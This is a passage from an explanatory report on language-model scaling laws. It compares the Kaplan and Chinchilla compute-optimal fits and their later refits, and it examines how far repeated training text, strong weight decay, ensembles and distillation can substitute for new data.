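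They also tested the two laws against each other. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the best model size is 4.68 billion parameters by Kaplan's law and 2.86 billion by theirs. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss. They then repeated the comparison with nearly 600 times as much compute. Gopher, an earlier model from the same laboratory, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 parts of the Pile, a varied collection of text for testing language models.

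### Why the two laws disagreed about text

Using 100 times the compute calls for 3.5 times as many tokens under Kaplan's law and about ten times as many under the Chinchilla law. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their runs, so a short run ended while the rate was still high and gave a worse result than it would have on a schedule matched to its length.

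In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with over 900 training runs, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They imitated Kaplan's setup, then corrected it step by step. On RefinedWeb, a large set of web text, the exponent for model size changed as follows.

| Setup | Best model size grows as |
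|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's setup | C^0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | C^0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | C^0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | C^0.57 |
| Constant learning rate after warmup, with training settings tuned for each model size | C^0.50 |

The schedule made little difference, and the final setup matched the Chinchilla law even though the learning rate was never lowered. The other corrections mattered more, and all of them affect small models most. The last layer of a model turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for about 10% of the compute in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest, so leaving it out greatly understates the compute small models use. The warmup, when the learning rate rises, lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which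 was longer than the smallest models' entire training should have been. They needed extra tokens to get past it, which made the best number of tokens appear to grow slowly with compute. Small models also went through too few training steps, because each step used about half a million tokens.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models in Kaplan's size range and left out the embedding tables, as Kaplan had done. The simulated models gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73, even though the simulation used the Chinchilla formula. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

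The two papers differ on how much of the gap comes from counting and how much from training settings. But both find that Kaplan's advice came from problems with small models, and that developers scaling up large models should follow the Chinchilla law.

### The loss formula and the best split

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The term A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to the limited amount of text. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss. The constants A and B set the size of each term, and the exponents α and β determine how fast it shrinks. The formula assumes that the model sees every token only once.

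With a fixed budget of C = 6ND, a 1% increase in parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The size term then falls by α percent of its value, and the text term rises by β percent of its value. At the best split, the two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute. If β is larger, the text term shrinks faster, so a developer needs less additional text and should put more of the compute into model size.

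The condition for the best split also keeps the ratio between the two terms constant, so they shrink at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

To cut the reducible loss tenfold along this path, a developer has to cut each term tenfold. That takes 10^(1/α) times the parameters and 10^(1/β) times the tokens.

### Two fits to the same experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 replication by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues from Epoch AI, found that these values fit the experiments badly. The researchers didn't have access to the original data, so they extracted 245 runs from a figure in the Chinchilla paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its point and the loss from the colour. They then refitted the formula without five outliers.

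The exponents published for the original fit were rounded too coarsely, and the more precise values, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, appeared only in comments in the paper's source file. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best solution, as one of Chinchilla's lead authors later confirmed. The original margin of error looked suspicious because justifying one so narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The original constants also imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Chinchilla was trained on 20.

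The refit gives α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, each with a standard error of 0.02, and a floor of 1.817 instead of 1.693. The recommended ratio is then about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods in the Chinchilla paper.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) examined another weakness in the Chinchilla paper, whose parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same models. Repeating the fit with three versions of the counts left the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. Multiplying every count by the same factor also kept the ratio steady as compute grew, but adding the same number to every count did not. Leaving out embeddings, as Kaplan had, can cause this additive kind of error. The analysis reuses the Chinchilla runs, so it shows that the fit is robust but provides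 no new evidence about other models or other text.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, did train new models, with 14 million to 600 million parameters, on up to 30 billion fresh tokens from a recent collection called Dolma-3. They found α = 0.283 and β = 0.435, with 95% intervals of 0.22 to 0.37 and 0.40 to 0.47. Applying the formulas above to all three sets of constants gives these multiples:

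| | Original Chinchilla fit | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | Fit by Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| α (parameters) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.283 |
| β (tokens) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.435 |
| **10x compute:** tokens | 3.5x | 3.1x | 2.5x |
| Parameters | 2.9x | 3.3x | 4.0x |
| Fall in reducible loss | 30% | 34% | 33% |
| **100x compute:** tokens | 12x | 9.4x | 6.1x |
| Parameters | 8.2x | 11x | 16x |
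| Fall in reducible loss | 51% | 56% | 55% |
| **Reducible loss ten times lower:** tokens | 3,240x | 540x | 200x |
| Parameters | 890x | 750x | 3,400x |
| Compute | 2.9 million x | 406,000x | 680,000x |

The fits nearly agree on the gain from ten times the compute. They disagree somewhat on how much more text it needs, and the fit by Qin and colleagues goes part of the way back towards Kaplan's. But their models are all small, and Kaplan's error came from relying on small models. Depending on where their two exponents fall within their intervals, ten times the compute could require 2.1 to 3.0 times the text.

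The highest estimate of the tokens needed for a tenfold cut in reducible loss is 16 times the lowest. The required increase in training text is a factor of 10^(1/β), so small changes in β change it greatly. Rounding the original β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the factor from 3,240 to 3,700. Within one standard error of the refitted β, the factor ranges from about 390 to 780.

The lowest compute requirement is 406,000 times Chinchilla's budget, or about 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is 12,000 times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, a 406,000-fold increase takes a little over nine years from any starting point.

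Another difficulty with the phrase "ten times lower" is that researchers calculate reducible loss by subtracting a fitted floor from the measured total loss. The previous section listed reducible loss among the quantities with a true zero, but that zero is an estimate. For Chinchilla, the original fit gives a reducible loss of 0.227 and the refit gives 0.157. The total loss can't fall tenfold. According to the refit, Chinchilla's total loss is about 1.97, and no amount of compute or text would bring it below 1.82.

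### Ten times the compute without the text

The best split is not the only workable one. The example from the first section was a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, whose developer gets ten times the compute. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives the following results for three of the options:

| Use of the extra compute | Parameters | Tokens | Fall in reducible loss |
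|---|---|---|---|
| More text only | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 27% |
| Larger model only | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 29% |
| Equal growth in both | 316 billion | 6.3 trillion | 34% |

A developer with no new text would still get most of the benefit of ten times the compute, but this conclusion depends on the fitted constants. With the original Chinchilla fit, enlarging only the model cuts the reducible loss by 20%, while adding only text cuts it by 30%, because under that fit the starting model was trained on too little text.

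Additional text matters much more for larger increases in compute. According to the refit, 100 times the compute reduces the loss by 56% with the best split, but by only 42% if it all goes into a larger model. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same 2 trillion tokens could not reduce the loss by more than 52%, because the text term would not change.

The 42% is probably too optimistic. A model with 10 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens has 0.2 tokens per parameter. The five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues removed all had fewer than 0.4, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. A model that is too large for its training text can also start to memorise it and get worse at predicting new text, whereas the formula predicts that a larger model always has a lower loss.

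### How well the formulas predict larger runs

Scaling laws save money only if formulas fitted to cheap runs can predict expensive ones. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) tested this on five published sets of language-model runs, one of which includes repeated text. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the cheaper runs in each set and used it to predict the loss of roughly the most expensive tenth of the runs. The typical error was 2.3% for the Chinchilla runs and ranged from 2.2% to 9.8% across the five sets.

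An error of 2.3% is almost as large as the whole effect of ten times the compute at Chinchilla's scale. By the refit, that much compute lowers Chinchilla's loss from 1.97 to 1.92, a fall of 2.7%. The comparison is rough because the test runs were smaller than Chinchilla and had more reducible loss left, so compute made a bigger difference to them. Bryant and Liu also propose their own formula, which keeps the predicted loss from rising without limit when there is very little text. It beat the Chinchilla formula on all five sets, so some of that formula's error comes from its shape rather than from noise.

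The largest fixed-budget runs in the Chinchilla paper used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Today's largest models take over 10²⁶ by Suleyman's figure, at least 30,000 times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and none at intermediate scales. They also found that at the upper end of their range, the best model size grew more slowly with compute than a power law would predict. If that continues, large models will need more text than the table suggests.

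The constants also hold only for one type of model, one source of text and one training method, as Bryant and Liu point out. Bi and colleagues (2024), whom Besiroglu and colleagues cite, found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text. The multiples in the table therefore apply to physical compute with everything else unchanged. They don't apply to a tenfold gain in effective compute from better methods, or to reinforcement learning.

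### From loss to test scores

Loss is a useful predictor because it tends to improve together with things users care about. Kaplan and colleagues found that as loss fell on the type of text used for training, it also fell on books, Wikipedia and other web pages, with a nearly constant gap between the losses. Predicting how many questions a model will answer correctly is harder than predicting its loss.

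Chinchilla and Gopher are a useful test case because they had the same compute and similar training text. The refit puts Chinchilla's reducible loss 14% below Gopher's, which is a difference of only 1.3% in total loss. It also implies that a model with the best split could have matched Gopher with about half the compute. The gains in test scores were larger, but very uneven:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
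|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

The same change in loss thus came with gains ranging from zero to 14 percentage points. On MMLU, Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, which included college mathematics and formal logic. Some of these differences may have causes other than the loss. Chinchilla was trained with a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. It was also trained on over four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material, although Hoffmann and colleagues consider this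 less of a concern for MMLU and BIG-bench.

Predicting a score usually takes two steps. A scaling law predicts the larger model's loss, and an S-shaped curve fitted to existing models then converts that loss into accuracy. For example, the refit gives losses of 2.000 and 1.974 for the two DeepMind models, which scored 60.0% and 67.6% on MMLU. Only one logistic curve passes through both points and runs from 25%, the score for random guessing, to 100%. Extending that curve gives an MMLU score of 81% with ten times Chinchilla's compute and 88% with 100 times.

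By this estimate, ten times the compute cuts wrong answers by a factor of 1.7, and 100 times the compute cuts them by a factor of 2.7, both far less than tenfold. Two points are just enough to draw the curve, so they can't show whether it is correct. Starting from the original Chinchilla constants instead gives 78% and 84%. A real forecast uses many more models, but it has the same two sources of error, the predicted loss and the shape of the curve.

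Forecasting without a scaling law is also difficult. In 2021, 73 experienced forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla had passed both by March 2022.

The second step assumes that two models with the same loss get the same score. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail for small models trained on repeated text. The researchers measured each model's loss on general web text and its average prediction error on 19 language tasks. A model with 2.2 billion parameters had a loss about 0.04 lower than a model with 700 million, but its error on the tasks was higher, at 1.34 bits per byte against 1.30. Still, in each of three comparisons at equal compute and equal amounts of unique text, the model with the lowest loss also did best on the tasks. Qin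 and colleagues also report that improvements in loss carried over to benchmarks. Loss therefore seems to predict large differences between models well but small ones poorly.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

On some tests, scores stay close to zero until models reach a certain size, then rise sharply. Researchers disagree about whether models gain a new ability at that size or whether the scoring makes gradual progress look sudden.

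Suppose a problem has ten steps that must all be right, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves 0.6% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Scores on a test that counts only complete solutions stay near zero and then rise steeply, while scores on a test that gives credit for each step rise steadily. On this account, the steep rise comes from the scoring rather than from a sudden change in the model.

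The argument proves that gradual improvement can cause a sudden rise in scores, but not that every sudden rise has this cause. A model might also learn a method, such as carrying digits in addition, that makes many steps reliable at once. Scores for individual steps, or the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, can help distinguish the two cases. If these measures also jump, the choice of test can't fully explain the rise.

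For someone who needs complete solutions, the rise is real either way. A model that solves 60% of problems is useful in ways that one that solves 0.6% is not, and a company could truthfully advertise it as "100x better", even though accuracy per step has only risen from 60% to 95%. Sudden rises also make the two-step method unreliable, because forecasters can learn almost nothing from models that all score near zero about where the curve will start to climb. They can partly avoid this by first predicting a smoother quantity, such as accuracy per step, and then converting it into complete solutions, but the conversion magnifies any error. If accuracy per step turns out to be 85% instead of the forecast 90%, the score for complete solutions will be 20% instead of 35%.

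## Training experiments with a fixed amount of text

The scaling laws in the previous section assume that every training token is new. A developer whose compute grows faster than its supply of text will eventually have to train on the same text again. In experiments with models of up to 9 billion parameters, training for four epochs (full passes through the text) worked nearly as well as a single pass over four times as much new text. Further repetition helps less and less, and eventually makes the model worse. Better training methods can delay that point, and the best ones do as well with 200 million tokens as ordinary training does with 750 million. But the best ones take thousands of times the compute of a single pass, and nobody has published a test of them on more than a few billion tokens.

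### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models on up to 900 billion tokens from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, and some went through the same text 1,500 times. In some experiments, the researchers kept the unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied model size and the number of epochs (passes through the text). In others, they kept compute fixed and replaced more and more of the fresh text with repeated text.

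One model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 178 billion tokens without repeating any text. Another of the same size trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs (full passes through the text), and its loss was only 0.5% higher. Smaller models trained for up to about four epochs also showed no significant drop in scores on a set of 19 language tasks.

To turn such results into a formula, the researchers assumed that every pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If that fraction is δ, the total value of the passes is

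D' = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + …

where U is the number of unique tokens and D' is the effective data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. They replaced this sum with a close approximation:

D' = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. The constant R* describes how quickly repeats lose their value. The best fit was R* = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 94% of the previous one. With a trillion unique tokens and four epochs, R is 3 and e^(−3/15.4) is 0.823, so the effective data is 1 + 15.4 × (1 − 0.823), or about 3.7 trillion tokens.

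| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique text | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 39% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 0% |

By this formula, increasing effective data tenfold takes 14.5 epochs, which use 45% more compute than one pass over ten times as much fresh text. The 8.7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the formula predicts. According to the paper's equation for loss, removing about a sixth of such a model's fresh text would raise its loss by 0.5%, so the four epochs were worth roughly 3.3 passes over fresh text instead of the predicted 3.7.

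Computer code can also make up for a shortage of text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the training text with Python programs without lowering the scores on language tasks. They suggest doubling the data with code and then training for four epochs, which gives eight times as many tokens as one pass over the original text. Only developers who aren't already training on code can do this.

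### How firm the ceiling is

In the same law, parameters also lose value once a model is larger than the best size for its unique text. Their constant is 5.3, so even an infinitely large model counts as only 6.3 times that size. The researchers tried several versions of the law on the same 182 training runs, and the ceilings differed enormously:

| Version | Ceiling on effective text | Ceiling on effective parameters | Variation in loss explained | Fresh text that would match unlimited compute |
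|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only text loses value | 3.9x | None | 74% | 28x |
| Published law | 16.4x | 6.3x | 78% | 9.8x |
| Exact sum instead of the approximation | 96x | 2.7x | 81% | 9.5x |

The last column follows from the other constants in the law. It gives how much fresh text, as a multiple of the unique text, a compute-optimal model would need to reach the same loss in a single pass. In the two versions that fit best, unlimited compute is equivalent to slightly less than ten times the text, but the versions differ completely in how much of the gain comes from repetition and how much from larger models.

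Repetition can do harm, but none of these versions of the formula allows for that. The loss of models trained for 44 epochs started rising partway through training. The researchers left most such runs out of the fit because the formula can only represent a loss that falls or levels off. With 100 million unique tokens, the best results came from models with 20 to 60 times the parameters and epochs of the best single-pass model, using about 7,000 times the compute.

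The effect of repetition also depends on what share of the text is repeated. Muennighoff and colleagues always repeated the entire text. They cite an earlier experiment by Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model significantly worse.

### Weight decay and ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can get on a fixed set of text with unlimited compute. Most of their experiments used only 200 million tokens of web text, which made it practical to train models of up to 1.4 billion parameters for many epochs. Their baseline was ordinary training, with the number of epochs and the learning rate tuned for each model size. Adding epochs or parameters helped at first and then led to overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training text that don't carry over to new text.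 The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The baseline's lowest loss was 3.75.

They then increased weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if many steps push it in the same direction, so details that appear in a single document affect the model less. This is a form of regularization, which means any method that discourages overfitting. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. The best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest models.

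With these settings, larger models were always better, and the loss followed a simple curve:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. The second term shrinks towards zero as the model grows, so the loss gets ever closer to 3.43 without reaching it. A limit of this kind is an asymptote. Kim and colleagues compare methods by their asymptotes because these show the best result that each could achieve with unlimited compute. The drawback is that an asymptote is an extrapolation, in this case from four model sizes. It varied by up to 0.02 when they repeated the runs with different random seeds.

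An ensemble of several models lowers the loss further. The models train separately on the same text, each with different random starting values and the text in a different order. The ensemble averages their outputs to predict the next token, which cancels some of the mistakes that the models don't share. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reaches a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. In the best ensembles, the members trained for twice as many epochs as is best for a single model, with half the weight decay, so they overfitted more than a single model should. As both the number and the size of the members grow, the estimated loss approaches 3.17.

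To express these gains as savings in text, Kim and colleagues also trained the baseline on up to 1.6 billion tokens and worked out how much text it would need for the same loss:

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss (baseline) or asymptote | Saving in text at the asymptote | Saving measured without asymptotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with tuned epochs | 3.75 | 1x | 1x |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29x | 2.09x (one model with 1.4 billion parameters) |
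| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17x | 3.75x (five such models) |

The baseline already repeats its text, so these savings are in addition to any from repetition. But they require far more compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best single-pass model for 200 million tokens would have 10 million parameters. The ensemble of five had 700 times as many parameters in total, and its members trained for 16 epochs, so it used about 11,000 times the compute.

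### Distillation and the mathematics result

An ensemble also takes more computation to use, because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues avoided this with distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the output of a "teacher". Their teacher, an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, had a loss of 3.32. It generated new text, and they trained a single 300-million-parameter student on a mixture of that text and the original. The student reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. A single teacher of the same size as the student also reduced the loss, to around 3.43. Distillation therefore reduces the computation needed to run the finished model, but the developer still has to train the teacher first.

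The largest saving they report is 17.5-fold, in continued training on mathematics. They started with Llama 3.2 3B, a finished model from Meta, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens from a mathematical collection. They compared the result with a model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the collection's original settings.

| Training of Llama 3.2 3B | Average score on three mathematics tests |
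|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and several epochs | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

The ensemble beat the model trained on all the text, but the comparison was uneven. Smaller batches, meaning less text per training step, produced almost 40% of the ensemble's improvement over the original settings, and the 73-billion-token model wasn't trained with them. With equally good settings, that model might have beaten the ensemble. Strong weight decay, the most important change in the other experiments, didn't help here. The result is good evidence that developers can use small specialised collections much better than they did, but weak evidence that they can generally train on 17.5 times less text.

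### Larger models or more epochs

A developer with more compute and no new text has to choose between a larger model and more epochs. Under the 2023 law, extra parameters lose their value about three times as fast as repeated text, so most of the compute should go into epochs. Lovelace and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in 2026. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens.

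For each run, they calculated the loss that the Chinchilla formula would predict if repeats were as good as fresh text. The actual loss was higher, and they treated the difference as a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

with a single new constant, P. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. A fuller version has three more exponents, which allow the penalty to grow faster than in proportion. Unlike the 2023 law, both versions can represent a loss that rises with further epochs.

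Although the law penalises large models, it favours them when compute and text are fixed, because a larger model leaves less compute for repeats. Training compute is 6 × N × U × (1 + R), so with a fixed budget and fixed text, N × (1 + R) is a constant, K. Then R × N equals K − N, and the penalty becomes P × (K − N)/U, which shrinks as the model gets larger and reaches zero when there is only a single epoch.

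Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the 2023 law. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted the underlying Chinchilla formula to points from the original Chinchilla experiments on C4 rather than to their own runs. These constants explain only 71% of the variation in loss among Muennighoff's single-pass runs, which involve no repetition. Refitted constants explain 99%. With the refitted formula, the constant for excess parameters rises from 5.3 to about 3,300, so excess parameters lose hardly any value and the formula no longer favors small models. The estimate that unlimited compute is worth about ten times the text depends on the same faulty constants, so it isn't reliable either.

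They also tested the laws directly by training the model that each one identifies as best for a given budget. These are the results, with perplexity, the measure they report, converted to loss:

| Unique tokens and compute | Chinchilla law | 2023 law | Lovelace's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.23 (280 million parameters, 12 epochs) | 3.17 (500 million, 7 epochs) | 3.13 (700 million, 5 epochs) |
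| 500 million, 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.94 (390 million, 8 epochs) | 2.93 (550 million, 6 epochs) | 2.92 (700 million, 5 epochs) |
| 500 million, 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3.02 (700 million, 10 epochs) | 2.96 (950 million, 7 epochs) | 2.88 (2.2 billion, 3 epochs) |

The larger model with fewer epochs performed better each time. Doubling the compute for the same 500 million tokens made the model worse under the two older laws, so a poor choice of model size and epochs can waste all the added compute.

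Muennighoff and colleagues had earlier found the opposite in a test with over 400 times the largest of these budgets. On 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law recommends, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss than a model of the recommended size. Text was less scarce in their test, with about 0.3 parameters per unique token, against 0.8 to 4.4 in the table above. Smaller models trained for more epochs may therefore still be better when text is only moderately scarce.

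The best model size and number of epochs also depend on weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 reduces the overfitting constant P by about 70%, which makes additional epochs worthwhile again. With 250 million tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP, the optimum under their law is 3 billion parameters and two epochs with ordinary weight decay, and 1 billion parameters and six epochs with strong weight decay. The second model reached a loss of 3.01, compared with 3.14 for the first.

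This supports Kim and colleagues' main finding, but only when compute is high enough relative to the amount of text. Strong weight decay makes single-pass training worse, and with 250 million tokens it starts to help only at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 170 times the compute of a single pass over the same text at 20 tokens per parameter. If that ratio also holds for large models, a developer with ten times the compute and no new text would be well short of that point.

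### Masked text and models that predict in any order

Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. They seemed to offer another way to train with less text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that they outperform ordinary models when both train on repeated text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives a scaling law for their loss based on parameters, epochs and unique text.

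Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, showed that most of the diffusion models' advantage came from regularizing the ordinary models too weakly. They trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. The diffusion losses are upper bounds on the true values, so the two models are about equally good with strong weight decay.

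Hiding tokens still helps a little when combined with ordinary training. Xu and colleagues had each model predict the next token twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy with random tokens hidden. This lowered the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that, with 200 to 400 million tokens of text, adding the method to strong weight decay helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

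### Why model size changes the value of text

In the Chinchilla formula, the terms for parameters and text are separate, so additional text lowers the loss of a small model and a large model by the same amount. Xu and colleagues found that this is wrong when text is scarce. The gap in loss between training on 100 million and 400 million unique tokens widened as models grew, because small models couldn't make full use of the additional text. Their law, SoftQ, combines the two terms:

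L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The exponent ρ determines how sharply the limiting factor switches from model size to the amount of text. The researchers fitted SoftQ and the Chinchilla formula to runs on up to 300 million tokens, then used both to predict the losses for 400 million. SoftQ was off by about 0.006 and the Chinchilla formula by 0.031.

Bryant and Liu conclude that, with a fixed amount of text, making a model larger than a certain size makes it worse, even with infinite compute. Their law has separate terms for a model that is too small, too little training, and overfitting. With unlimited training, the terms that remain are a/N^α for size and c × N^γ/U^δ for overfitting. As the model grows, the first term falls and the second rises, so there is a best size, proportional to U^(δ/(α+γ)). This contradicts the asymptotes that Kim and colleagues calculated, which assume that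 larger models always do better. Both can be right for their own experiments, since Kim and colleagues retuned weight decay for each model size, while Bryant and Liu's law describes a fixed training recipe. It isn't known whether retuning would still work for models far above 1.4 billion parameters.

Bryant and Liu also account for the price of data. If text is free, their method gives the Chinchilla split between parameters and tokens. As text gets more expensive, the cheapest way to reach a given loss is to buy less text and train on it for more epochs.

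Qin and colleagues connect the two extremes of unlimited text and unlimited compute. They keep the 2023 formula for effective data but let R* vary with the model and the text:

R* = K × (U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

With no repeats, their law is the Chinchilla formula. With unlimited repeats, it gives the lowest loss that a model of a certain size can reach when trained on a fixed amount of text. Between these extremes, it shows whether compute, text or model size limits a training run.

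Both exponents are negative, so repetition helps less for larger models and for models with more text per parameter. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, unlimited repetition makes the text worth 5 times as much for a model with 600 million parameters and 3 times as much for one with 3 billion. Extending the formula to 70 billion parameters gives a factor of 1.6. If that were true, repetition would help the largest models little.

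However, the largest model Qin and colleagues trained themselves had 600 million parameters. Muennighoff's 8.7-billion-parameter model provides a rough check on their estimates at a larger size. Qin's constants imply that its four epochs were worth one epoch on 2.7 times as much fresh text, while the measured loss implies about 3.3 times as much. This is only one run, and the two teams used different text, but it suggests that the value of repetition falls more slowly as models grow than Qin and colleagues estimate.

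### How much of a tenfold need repetition can cover

The fits to experiments with fresh text give the amount of additional text that each kind of improvement requires. The 2023 formula converts these amounts into epochs over the text a developer already has:

| Improvement | Text needed | Epochs over the existing text |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, used in the best way | 2.5 to 3.5 times | 3 to 4 |
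| 100 times the compute, used in the best way | 6 to 12 times | 7 to 20 |
| Reducible loss ten times lower | 200 to 3,240 times | Not possible |

The evidence is strongest for a tenfold increase in compute. Training for four epochs on the same text meets almost all of the need for additional data, a finding supported by experiments on models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. A developer that already trains for several epochs has already gained much of the benefit of repeating text, and one that has far more than 20 tokens per parameter should expect less benefit.

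Matching a full tenfold increase in text, roughly what 100 times the compute calls for, is less certain. Under the 2023 formula, 14 or 15 epochs would be enough, but in the later experiments many models overfit before then. Strong weight decay could make up part of the difference, because it starts to help at close to this much extra compute. A cautious estimate is that repetition supplies a factor of three to four and regularization up to another factor of two. Ensembles could close the remaining gap, but on the evidence so far they need much more than 100 times the compute.

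These estimates come from experiments on far less text than the largest models use. GPT-4's training text, estimated at 13 trillion tokens, is about 300 times the unique text in Muennighoff's four-epoch run and 8,000 times the largest amount in Kim's experiments with web text. Kim and colleagues found that their methods cut the text needed by a factor of more than five at every amount they tried, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the saving would persist with more text. But at 20 trillion tokens, the curves predict a reducible loss of only about 0.1, and their floors differ by up to 0.07. An error of that size in a floor could make the saving look much larger than it is or make it disappear.

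Extrapolating these studies to much more text gives very uncertain predictions. For an infinitely large model with strong weight decay and 20 trillion unique tokens, Kim's curves predict a loss of about 2.0, while Xu's SoftQ predicts about 1.0. The curves already differ by 0.4 at 200 million tokens, where both teams trained models, and this may be because the teams split text into tokens differently. The rest of the difference comes from extending the curves to 100,000 times as many tokens.

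## Training experiments with data that models generate

A developer who has already used the available human text several times can have a model write more. In experiments with small models, replacing a third of ordinary web text with pages that another model had rewritten cut the training tokens needed for a given loss by a factor of 5 to 10. Models also generate their own training data in reinforcement learning. They can write as many attempts at a problem as the compute allows, but problems with reliable graders are scarce. A developer may be able to use ten times the reinforcement-learning compute without new problems, though estimates of how much this improves a model differ widely.

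### When models train on their own output

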